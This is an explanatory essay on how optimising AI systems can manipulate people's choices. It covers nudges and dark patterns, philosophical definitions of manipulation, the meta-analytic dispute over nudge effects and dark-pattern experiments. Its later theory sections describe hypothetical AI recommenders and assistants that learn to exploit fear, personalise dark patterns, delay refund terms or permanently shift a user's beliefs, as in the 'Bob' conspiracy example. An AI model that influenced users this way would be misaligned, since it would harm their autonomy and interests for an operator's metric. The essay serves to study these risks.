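# How autonomous optimising AI systems can manipulate human choices

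## What nudges, dark patterns and manipulation are

People's choices depend partly on how the options are presented, including which one comes first, which one takes effect if they do nothing, what the wording emphasises and how many clicks it takes to refuse. Shops, governments and websites arrange these details on purpose, and over the past two decades economists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied the effects under the names of nudges and dark patterns. In most of that research a person chose the arrangement, but AI systems can now choose it. Given a target such as sales, time spent or user approval, a system can search for the presentation, wording or sequence of messages that raises it most, tailor the result to each person and keep adjusting it. In doing so, the system may end up manipulating people even though nobody asked it to.

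### Choice architecture and nudges

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to someone choosing between them. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) explains it with an imaginary school cafeteria. The director of food services finds that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at either end of the line. She could use this to improve their diet, to maximise profit, or to favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes. She could also try to reproduce what the children would pick "on their own", but it is unclear what that would mean, since the food has to be in some order and the order affects what they pick. Anyone who arranges or presents options to others is a choice architect, including a doctor who describes treatments to a patient and an official who lays out a ballot paper.

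A nudge is a change in choice architecture, the way options are presented, that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or changing their cost much. The term comes from a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who added that a nudge must take little effort or money to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes options.

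The usual example of a nudge is the default, the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. Defaults work partly through inertia and partly because the pre-set option seems to be the recommended one. Almost every choice needs a default, so somebody has to pick one. The main alternative is to require an answer. Thaler and colleagues report that Illinois requires drivers who renew a licence to say whether they want to be organ donors.

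*Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices* (Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) describes a large European railway that began adding a seat reservation, for a euro or two, to every online ticket unless the customer unticked a box. The share of tickets with a reservation rose from 9% to 47%, which was worth $40 million a year to the railway. This was a before-and-after comparison without randomly assigned groups, so something else may have contributed, but it is hard to think of what else would explain most of such a large increase.

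The railway's customers kept all their options and could refuse with one click, so the ticked box fits the definition of a nudge, whether or not it benefited them. Thaler and Sunstein recommended nudges that leave people better off by their own judgment, but the technique works just as well for a seller. Software installers, for example, often have a helpful default for the type of installation and a self-serving one that signs the user up for promotional email.

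### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards choices that serve the provider against the users' own interests or wishes. Harry Brignull, a designer of user interfaces, coined the term in 2010 and now prefers "deceptive patterns". His catalogue has fifteen kinds, of which four will do here:

- The pre-ticked box adds something the customer did not ask for, such as travel insurance on a flight.
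- The hidden cost turns up late. A fare of 89 euros on the search page becomes 124 at payment, after the customer has typed in every passenger's name.
- False urgency is a countdown or a low-stock message with nothing behind it. On some shopping sites the stock figure falls on a fixed, repeating schedule.
- The obstructed cancellation makes leaving much harder than joining. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that takes subscriptions with one click but requires a phone call, during limited hours, to cancel. Thaler's word for this sort of friction is "sludge".

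The boundaries are less clear than the list implies. Busch and Fletcher (2024) argue in *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* that a design can harm users without being false, deceptive or intentional. A true message about stock levels can still mislead if its framing is alarmist, and a pop-up can nag users without deceiving them. Their project had support or input from several organisations, including Amazon and TikTok, although a definition that doesn't require intent would bring more of those companies' conduct under regulation.

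Whether a technique is manipulative also depends on context. A pre-selected "go to checkout" button is convenient for someone who has finished shopping, while a pre-selected insurance policy may be a trap. The difference lies in whose interest the default serves and whether the customer would endorse it on reflection. This test is hard to apply because, as Busch and Fletcher point out, harm has to be judged against some alternative page, and no perfectly neutral page exists to serve as the baseline.

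### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Suppose a travel agent wants a customer to buy insurance. If the agent points out that the fare is non-refundable and that she has changed two of her last five trips, that is rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence she can examine. If the agent refuses to hand over a ticket she has already paid for until she buys the policy, that is coercion, which constrains her options until only one makes sense. If the agent falsely tells her that Norway turns away uninsured visitors, that is deception, which works by making her believe something false. The agent could also wait until she is tired and flustered, then remark that careful mothers always take the cover. Most people would call this manipulation, even though it removes no option and need not include a false statement.

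Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat deception as a special case of manipulation. So do Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. But the two groups use "persuasion" differently. Susser and colleagues use it to mean rational persuasion, which they contrast with manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues use it for any influence intended to change a belief or behaviour, so they count manipulation as a kind of persuasion. This difference in terminology affects how to read experiments. A finding that an AI model "persuaded" people may mean that it gave them good reasons, influenced them in some other way, or both. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of mind doesn't show which kind of influence caused it.

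### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making in a way the person does not notice and could not easily notice. This definition suits website design well, and it explains why people feel played when they find out. It fits guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure less well, because the target can hardly miss them. Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who uses such tactics openly has usually tried and failed to hide the strategy. That seems strained for some of the cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), such as the teenager who nags for a new phone and makes no secret of why.

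Another approach defines manipulation by its effect on the target's reasoning. The simplest version is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. If this means producing behaviour with no input from deliberation at all, as in popular (and probably exaggerated) accounts of subliminal advertising, hardly any everyday manipulation would qualify. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition covers far too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to a job interview. In Massimo Renzo's recent version, the manipulator instead uses the target's reasoning and interferes with it, so that the target fails to respond properly to the reasons she has. A defender of this view then has to specify whether those are the reasons she recognises or the ones that really bear on her situation.

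Robert Noggle and Anne Barnhill argue that manipulation induces a faulty mental state. This can be a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little to the choice. The account can explain why the true but alarming stock message is manipulative, since it misdirects the customer's attention even though her belief is correct. Defenders of the account disagree about whose standard determines what is faulty. Claudia Mills requires that the manipulator know the reasons on offer are bad, while others require only that the reasons be bad. Some philosophers also count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, because a nagging relative can make refusal tiresome without inducing any faulty belief or feeling.

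The accounts disagree about ordinary cases, such as a cancellation page that asks a subscriber five times whether she is sure. The page hides nothing and its questions contain no falsehoods, so on the hidden-influence account it is annoying and perhaps unfair, but not manipulative. Accounts that count pressure would class it as manipulation. Few philosophers require that manipulation harm its target, since one can manipulate a friend into staying away from an abusive partner. Whether manipulation requires intent is also disputed, which matters a good deal when software does the influencing. A broad working definition of manipulation, which leaves these points open, is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning.

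Nudges fall on both sides of that line. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because they help people reflect. They find placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria "plausibly manipulative" because it works outside awareness, though they add that it may still be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes the common defence that, because some arrangement is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately cannot be manipulative. In its example, passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes.

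### Optimising systems

An optimising system selects its actions, by learning or search, to raise a measured objective. Software that sells insurance on a travel site is a small example. Its objective might be insurance revenue per visitor. Its possible actions are the twelve versions of a page it can show, which combine three wordings, two positions and a box that starts ticked or empty. Its feedback is a record of what each visitor then did. Learning means using that record to change its behaviour, for instance by showing the better-selling pages more often.

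The loop can run without any information about why a visitor bought. It records a sale in the same way whether the visitor understood a clear explanation of the cover or was confused by a double negative. Outcomes that the objective leaves out also have no effect on the loop. For example, if travellers regret the purchase and ask for refunds three months later, the loop will not adjust unless the operator (the company that deploys the system and sets its objective) has included refunds in the objective.

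Reinforcement learning trains a system to repeat the actions that bring more reward, a number that stands for the objective. The system starts with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each try, the training algorithm makes actions that brought more reward than expected more likely, and the others less likely. The system must sometimes try actions that look worse, because it might otherwise never find a better one. The method can also optimise the total reward over many steps, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still become more likely if it leads to situations that bring reward later. For example, a system rewarded for sales can learn to repeat a hotel recommendation that brings in no money on Monday if the people who receive it tend to buy a tour on Friday. Developers also train language models this way. The action is then the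 text the model produces, and the reward may be a rating from a user or another model.

### One travel booking in three versions

Imagine a traveller who books a flight to Oslo on a site that earns commission on insurance.

In the first version, a human designer put the insurance under the fare, ticked the box in advance and wrote the line beside it. Every visitor sees the same page. A regulator who wants to know why the box is ticked can ask the designer, and may also find the reason in an email from the marketing department.

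In the second version, the designer supplies six headlines, four layouts, a ticked box and an empty one, and software picks the page by automated tests. It assigns visitors to the 48 combinations at random, counts the sales and sends more and more traffic to the combinations that sell best. In 2008, Goldstein and colleagues advised firms to run a simpler test, in which they would send half their emails as plain text and half in HTML, count how many recipients switched format, and set future defaults accordingly. That test measures what customers prefer, because switching is easy and the test counts switches. Counting insurance sales does not measure preference in the same way, since a layout that explains the policy and one that hides the box score the same if they sell equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm of this type, which tries out interface elements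 and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, and notes that it could settle on influences we would call manipulation if a human had chosen them deliberately.

In the third version, the traveller talks to an assistant instead of using a fixed page. The assistant is a language model that has a record of her earlier trips, and its operator keeps training it on the outcome of conversations. She types that she must be in Oslo by Friday for her sister's wedding. The assistant finds a flight with a change in Copenhagen, mentions the connection she missed last year, and then offers the insurance. This could be good advice, since someone with a tight connection and a wedding to reach has a real reason to insure. Training could also have reinforced this behaviour because frightened people buy more, and the message might read the same either way.

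As early as 2019, Susser and colleagues described digital interfaces as choice architectures that configure themselves in real time from data about the user and keep learning as she uses them. Conversation gives the system far more possible actions. Nobody can write out everything the assistant might say in advance, as one can with 48 pages. A regulator also has no single page to inspect, because the next traveller will get different sentences. The influence may also build up over weeks without any one message looking wrong.

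The designer of the first page chose the influence and could defend or regret it. For the tested page, a person wrote each part, but the combination was selected by sales count. For the assistant, an operator set the objective, developers built the training process and a traveller told it about a bad day in an airport. None of them chose to bring up the missed connection just before the price of the policy, so it is unclear who or what did.

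## Trials of choice environments designed by people

Most of the measured evidence on choice architecture comes from trials of presentations designed by people. A researcher or a government office picks a change, such as a reminder letter or a pre-ticked box, randomly assigns people to see it or not, and compares what the groups (called arms) do next. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the change caused the difference in that trial. There are hundreds of trials of nudges and far fewer of dark patterns, and researchers still disagree about what the nudge trials show overall.

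### How much nudges change behaviour on average

Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, reviewed nudge trials and concluded that the average effect is smaller than researchers often report. They also concluded that effects vary too much between settings for anyone to reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, do nothing or backfire.

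The dispute over the average started with *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of more than 200 studies with over two million participants. It found an average effect of d = 0.43 (0.45 before a correction). The statistic d is the difference between the average outcomes of people who were and weren't nudged, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of the people who got no nudge. Changing the structure of a choice, such as its default, had larger effects than changing the information people got or adding aids such as reminders.

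Trials that find no effect often go unreported, and this publication bias raises pooled estimates. One sign of it is that small trials report larger effects than large ones, because a small trial needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern in their data. They judged the bias to be moderate and kept 0.43 as their main estimate, although they calculated that severe bias would leave an average of only 0.08.

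Two critical letters appeared in the same journal in July 2022. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predict the data best. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. For nudges as a whole, the data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well, so "no evidence" in the title does not mean evidence that there is no effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the average rose to 0.11 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. For nudges that only change information, the evidence was about 34 to one against an effect.

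In the other letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

All these corrections involve guessing what the missing trials found. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this by obtaining the complete records of two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that use behavioural science to improve government services. A typical nudge was a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

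Much of this gap comes from the size of the trials. In DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, the median arm had 484 people in the journal sample and 10,006 in the nudge units. The typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, and its estimate had to reach roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the estimate has to be about three times too high by chance to reach that threshold. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten of the trials with no significant result, so the published estimates were bound to be too high on average. In the final version of the paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, since academics more often dealt with people face to face while the nudge units mostly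 sent letters and emails.

The figure of 1.4 points is probably the best single estimate for messages of this kind, but it does not cover defaults, which tend to have larger effects. Only one of the nudge units' trials changed a default, and DellaVigna and Linos left it out. The railway's pre-ticked reservation box, which went with a rise of 38 points, was also a default. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the nudge units' results. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the measured effect, but people who worked on nudges for a living came much closer, with a median of 1.95.

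Later work mostly supports a small average effect. A 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues cites a meta-analysis of preregistered trials, in which researchers commit to a plan before they collect data, that found an average of 0.23 without correcting for publication bias. The review also reports that the nudge units' average increase relative to the control groups fell from 8% to 6.4% when a later analysis dropped an invalid paper. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 trials. Its average was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after it, although it included financial incentives and other methods as well as nudges.

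*Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a similar analysis, limited to nudges, that pooled 14 meta-analyses with about 30 million participants. The corrected average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the meta-analyses were of low or critically low quality, so the pooled result cannot settle whether nudges have an effect.

Theory also gives a reason to expect small average effects. Szaszi and colleagues cite the "piranha theorem", under which a behaviour that depends on many things at once cannot have many large and predictable causes, because they would interfere with one another. The same interference can occasionally produce a large effect when several causes happen to line up.

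### Large effects behind a small average

The evidence suggests that nudges vary widely in their effects, so governments cannot rely on a small benefit from each one adding up to a lot of good across millions of people. If publication bias is severe, 95% of effects would fall between d = −0.92 and d = 1.08. Szaszi and colleagues compare this to a sleeping pill that adds an average of 8 minutes of sleep a night but might add 108 minutes or take away 92, with no way for a patient to know which.

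Even defaults, which are among the most reliable nudges, sometimes fail. In one meta-analysis that Szaszi and colleagues discuss, 17% of default studies found no effect and 3.5% found a negative one. In one study, researchers posted some people a colonoscopy appointment and left others to book their own. In the group left to book, 63% attended, and attendance was 22% lower in the group sent appointments.

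Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose a clinic sends a reminder to 1,000 patients. Half of them are forgetful, and the reminder raises their attendance from 60% to 70%. The other half feel nagged, and their attendance falls from 60% to 50%. A trial would find no average effect, even though the reminder changed what about 100 people did. Someone who could tell the two groups apart would send it only to the forgetful patients, raising their attendance by ten points without lowering anyone else's. Effects can also cancel out between trials, when a message helps in one city and backfires in another. The spread in the meta-analyses is between trials, so it does not directly show how much people within a trial differed.

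Researchers disagree about how much of the spread is real. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), an article on a research-methods blog, points out that 91% of the estimates in the Mertens data are positive. The models behind the lowest corrected averages, 0.04 and −0.01, assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Few published trials show this, so under these models, researchers must have left many negative results unpublished. But the published estimates would look much the same if nudges seldom backfired, most did very little and a few did a lot, so they cannot show which explanation is true.

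Under the same two models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44. The positive half of any wide bell curve has a positive average, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. They indicate how strong the successful nudges are if the spread is real, but they don't help anyone pick those nudges in advance.

Part of the spread is probably an artefact. In their 2022 letter, Szaszi and colleagues noted that much of it may come from publication bias that is stronger in some areas than others. The way outcomes are measured also adds to the spread. Replication Index traces the largest effect in the collection, d = 3.08, to a cafeteria study of portion sizes. Many diners finished their main dish and so had the same score, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated d. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.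 *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) argues that averages over such different studies are often meaningless, since they combine results that have no common scale and include some that do not test the question.

Szaszi and colleagues list eight factors that may change the effect of a default, including how much the chooser cares about the subject and whether the default looks like a recommendation. These factors can interact in 247 ways, far more than researchers could test one by one. The exercise that Stehlík describes found no factor that reliably identifies the contexts where nudges succeed.

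A company that can test many versions of a message has less need to predict which one will work best. Suppose that 20 versions have true effects that average zero, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of them will typically add between three and four points. Finding it takes a lot of visitors, and part of the apparent winner's lead will be luck. DellaVigna and Linos consider their own average of 1.4 points a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do, partly because an agency that tests several letters can then use the best one.

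### Experiments on dark patterns

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered American adults an identity-theft protection plan during what seemed to be an ordinary survey. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception at the end. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version pre-selected "accept" and labelled it as recommended, and the alternative was a vague "other options" button that led to more questions. The aggressive version added pages of information about identity theft and made people wait out a countdown timer before they could refuse.

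Strahilevitz (2022) reported in slides presented to California's privacy regulator that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people shown the mild version and 42% of those shown the aggressive one. Some people quit partway through the experiment. Counting them as refusals changes the figures to 11%, 25% and 37%, which implies that roughly one in eight people in the aggressive group quit.

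Those who stayed were in a worse mood after the aggressive version. The mild version caused no backlash, even though it more than doubled acceptance. It may therefore be the better choice for a company that wants customers to come back, though a company that counts only sign-ups would pick the aggressive version, even after allowing for the people who left. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version than better educated ones.

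Luguri and Strahilevitz then tested tactics separately in a second experiment. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were the most effective, while messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance. In both experiments, the price of the plan made little difference to acceptance when the offer used dark patterns. This is some evidence that people were not weighing up the offer, which is hard to infer from an acceptance rate alone.

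Strahilevitz and three colleagues have since run a larger test of privacy choices, described in University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. They built a convincing imitation of a video streaming service and asked more than 1,700 people, recruited to match the US adult population, to sign up as testers. Each person made six privacy choices. Depending on the experimental group, the site repeatedly asked people to reconsider, made important information less visible, set defaults that gave away data, or required extra clicks to refuse. Several of these dark patterns influenced people's choices, even among the half of participants who had been told to protect their privacy as much as possible. They affected people of all incomes, ages and levels of education.

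In the streaming experiment, half the participants had a clear goal, and the dark patterns led many of them away from it. This is a little surprising because *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) summarises evidence that an ordinary nudge's effect depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, and that telling them about the nudge makes no difference. One possible explanation is that extra clicks and hidden information make a goal harder to achieve, however firmly a person holds it.

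The increases of 15 and 31 points in the first experiment are far larger than the nudge units' 1.4 points, but the comparison isn't fair. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested several tactics together on people who were already at a screen and had to get past them to finish, while a government letter may go unopened. There are also far fewer dark-pattern experiments, so it is harder to check them for the publication bias that inflated the nudge results.

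### How common dark patterns are on shopping sites

Experiments cannot show how often people meet these designs, so Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. Their program opened product pages, added items to the cart and went to the checkout, saving the text along the way. Software then grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers read through the groups looking for dark patterns.

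"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11% of the roughly 11,000 it examined. More popular sites were more likely to have them. Some 183 sites used deceptive patterns, such as a "limited-time" discount that restarts whenever the page reloads. The study also identified 22 outside companies that sold ready-made dark patterns to shops, two of which openly advertised features for deceptive messages.

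The 11% figure is a lower bound, because the program examined only the text on a sample of product pages and would have missed visual designs such as a pale grey refusal button. The figure is also seven years old, and it covers only the designs themselves, not how many shoppers saw each one or what they did next.

### What these studies hold fixed

The trials and surveys share five features: a short list of known tactics, the same version for everyone in a trial arm, a single decision, an identifiable designer, and a visible interface an auditor can record. These features make the results easier to interpret. But an optimising system need not have any of them, so each feature also leaves unmeasured some of the ways such a system could influence choices.

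Researchers test tactics they already know about. Mertens and colleagues sorted their nudges into nine techniques, and Mathur and colleagues sorted their dark patterns into 15 types. A trial can show that a default or a trick question works, but not how well the best of ten thousand untried sentences would work. Even human designers use tactics outside these lists. Strahilevitz is now studying California's rules on dark patterns with another team. According to the University of Chicago Law School, they have found that the rules are working, but that companies have begun to develop new kinds of dark pattern that the regulators did not anticipate.

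Everyone in the same arm of a trial gets the same treatment. Some of the nudge units' letters were personalised, but each trial still compared one type of letter with another across all its recipients. If 42% of people accept a plan under pressure, researchers can't tell from the trial whether the other 58% would have resisted any tactic or would have accepted under a different one. They can split the results afterwards by age or education, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did, but people of the same age and education may still respond in opposite ways. Measuring the gain from fitting the tactic to the person requires a different kind of experiment.

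These trials usually measure a single decision. Luguri and Strahilevitz recorded whether people accepted one plan, and even the six privacy choices on the streaming site took place during one sign-up. Such a trial cannot show whether people learn to spot a tactic, give up resisting it or cancel a month later. It also cannot measure influence that depends on the order of events, such as when agreeing to a small request today makes people more likely to agree to a larger one next week. Busch and Fletcher's description of "choice fatigue", in which people choose worse when they face too many choices or the same one too often, suggests that repetition matters. Adding up the effects of single pop-ups would therefore give a wrong estimate of the effect of a month of pop-ups.

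In these trials, a person also chose each tactic and can explain why. A trial measures the effect of a tactic once it is in place. It doesn't measure how likely a company is to arrive at that tactic, which is harder to judge from outside when software makes the selection. Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* describes tools from Facebook and Google that select adverts by clicks, much as the travel site's software selected pages by sales. Busch and Fletcher point out that companies can run tests like this on a huge scale, and recommend that regulators have access to the results. Without that access, the published trials may be a poor guide to what companies already know about influencing their customers.

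Finally, researchers have mostly studied interfaces that they can see and record. Deceptive Design ranks manipulative techniques by how visible they are. Nagging and guilt-inducing buttons are the most visible, and anyone can spot them. Next come tricks that an investigator can find by studying screenshots, then questionnaires that lead people to different offers depending on their answers, and then recommendation algorithms whose workings are not public. AI systems that learn from users and may respond differently to the same input on different occasions are the least visible. The shopping survey worked because a shop's product page is largely the same for a program as for a person. On a site that adapts to each visitor, the program would record only the page meant for a visitor like itself. An auditor would need a record of what the system showed to many different people, and preferably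 of the versions it tried and dropped.

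## Theoretical arguments about optimising systems that influence people

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what means and against whom. In the threat model for a dark pattern, a company picks a known trick and uses it on every visitor. A company that uses an optimising system may pick only the objective. The system then finds the trick, which may be new and may differ from one visitor to the next. Trials of human designs hold most of these factors fixed, so the arguments about optimising systems come mainly from theory, in the form of definitions, proofs and small invented examples. These can show when a system gains by influencing people, but not how much influence real systems have.

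### Hypernudges and autonomous choice architects

In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) compared a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. A driver can ignore either and accept a jolt or a longer journey. The hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, while the navigation adjusts to the driver. If she misses a turn, it works out a new route from her position and live traffic data.

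Yeung calls a nudge a "hypernudge" when software personalises and continuously updates it. The data flows in three directions. A user's behaviour changes what she sees next, the company keeps a record of that behaviour for other purposes, and trends across all users change what each of them sees. Hypernudges can also reach far more people at once than a physical nudge can. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a single change at Facebook can affect millions of people.

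Yeung describes hypernudges as extremely powerful, but the comparison shows only that they are fast and far-reaching. Ordinary nudges have small effects on average, and a message that software updates every second could still have little influence. Google Maps is also a benign example, because the driver chose the destination. A shop can use the same feedback loop to steer customers towards a goal that the shop chose.

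An autonomous choice architect is a system that runs such a loop without a person approving each change. The idea treats choice architecture as a series of selections. Setting a default means selecting an option from a list, and deciding between a default and a reminder means selecting a technique from a list. Once the lists exist, software can make these selections by predicting which entry will best serve the objective. As first proposed, the idea still required people to invent the designs on the list. Language models have largely removed this limit because they can write new messages as well as choose among existing ones.

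Some philosophers think optimising systems create a "responsibility gap", since it seems unfair to blame people for something they could neither predict nor control. For example, a restaurant's app might arrange the menu separately for each diner to raise long-term profit, and nobody at the restaurant could explain why one diner saw the steak first. The usual reply is that people wrote the software, chose to use it in this restaurant, told it to maximise profit, decided which parts of the menu it could change and shaped the data it learned from. That seems enough to make them answerable for the results in general. It is less clear that they are to blame for a particular menu that nobody could have foreseen, although an owner's ignorance is a choice if they never check what the system is doing.

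### How an optimising system differs from a human designer

Software can test thousands of versions of a page, where a designer might test a dozen. If the software picks versions at random, the gain grows much more slowly than the number of versions. In the earlier example with 20 versions, the best one typically added between three and four percentage points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 would add about 7.7, so testing 500 times as many versions only roughly doubles the gain. A learning system can do better because it can use early results to decide what to try next and build new versions from the ones that led to sales.

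Software can also fit the design to the individual. Suppose that half of a shop's customers are type X and half are type Y, and that they buy at these (invented) rates:

| Page | Type X | Type Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pre-ticked box | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| Urgency message | 6% | 34% | 20% |
| Each type's best page | 30% | 34% | 32% |

A shop that must show everyone the same page does best with the pre-ticked box, at 21%. Matching the page to each customer's type gives 32%. An ordinary trial would find that the two designs sell about equally well, so it would miss the gain from matching.

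Matching depends on guessing the customer's type correctly. If the system is right about a share p of customers of each type, the average purchase rate is 9% plus 23% times p. With 80% accuracy that comes to 27.4%, well above the 21% from showing everyone the box. With a coin toss it is 20.5%, which is slightly worse. The break-even point is 12/23, or about 52%, so matching raises sales even when the guesses are only slightly better than chance. The system doesn't need a theory of what makes someone type Y, since the time of day and the model of phone might be enough. The gain depends on the two types responding very differently, and would disappear if they responded alike.

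Planning over several steps increases sales further. Suppose that each customer visits twice, that the system starts with no information about her type, and that buying once doesn't affect whether she buys again. Showing the box both times sells 42 items per 100 customers. Showing the box first and then choosing the second page according to how she responded sells 43.3. Starting with the urgency message and adapting in the same way sells 44.0. A system that considers one visit at a time would never start with the urgency message, because it sells slightly less on the first visit. But her response to it reveals more about her type, since 85% of the people who buy after seeing it are type Y.

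Search can also find tactics that no person chose or could name. A human designer who puts a false countdown on a page knows that it is false, and many designers would reject the idea out of shame or fear of the law. An optimising system has no such restraints unless the operator builds them in. It might learn to load the refund terms half a second late because some customers then buy more, and the only visible sign would be a rise in sales. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) makes this point about online shops, whose recommendation software could learn to shift customers' preferences in ways that harm them, without anyone intending it.

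People who talk to a chatbot also volunteer their worries and plans in their own words. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) describes how a chatbot can build rapport by mirroring a user's emotions and can reinforce a bad mood over weeks or months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. A human manipulator can do the same, but only to a few people at once and without data on how fast each of them types. Influence is also harder to separate from the service in conversation, because any way an assistant phrases its answer will have some effect, whereas an online shop can remove a countdown timer and still sell shoes.

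### Why changing the person can pay

A system that can read a customer's state of mind is close to being able to change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises how this can happen. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a fixed rule assigns a reward to each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, which includes her beliefs, preferences and emotions, and let the reward depend on it.

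Write p₁ for the person's state of mind at the first step and a₁ for the system's first action. Leaving out the rest of the world, the system tries to maximise

r(p₁, a₁) + r(p₂, a₂) + r(p₃, a₃) + …

over some number of steps. The state p₂ depends partly on a₁, and p₃ depends partly on a₁ and a₂. An action that earns little today can therefore pay off by moving the person into a state in which later actions earn more. The formula doesn't mention manipulation, and the argument doesn't require that anyone wanted the person to change.

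Their example is a man called Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first exposure gives a reward of −100. It also turns him into a believer, and he values each later exposure at +100. Exposing Bob at every one of H steps therefore gives a total reward of −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). If doing nothing gives zero, the two policies are equal over two steps, and from three steps onwards the system's best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

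Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about systems that can permanently change a person's state of mind. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period changes the person. The theorem describes optimal policies, which training may not find. The example also assumes that a single exposure is enough to convert Bob, and this is the assumption most in need of evidence.

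### Control incentives in causal diagrams

A system has a control incentive when it can score higher on its objective by changing a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to look for one with a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows the system's decision, the relevant parts of the world and the objective, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects.

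In a causal diagram of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, one arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks. The system has a control incentive on opinions if being able to choose how its posts affect opinions, independently of their other effects, would change the expected number of clicks.

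Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the opinions, to the objective. If there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. A diagram can therefore show that a design creates no such incentive, but it cannot show that a design does create one, or how strong it is. Any conclusion from a diagram also depends on whether its arrows are drawn correctly.

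The definition requires both that the system can affect the opinions and that doing so helps it. An earlier version required only that control would be useful. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this overstated incentives by including things the system had no feasible way to bring about. The newer definition still doesn't cover every kind of influence, because a system with no control incentive may change people's opinions as a side effect that doesn't help it.

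The diagram also suggests a remedy. The operator can train a model to predict what the user would have clicked on with her original preferences, and reward the system for those predicted clicks instead of her actual ones. The system then gets no reward for changing her opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explain why this is difficult in practice. If the user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system rewarded according to her old preferences will keep political articles from her. The operator would have to update the model for changes she made herself but not for those the system caused, and nobody has a reliable way to tell them apart.

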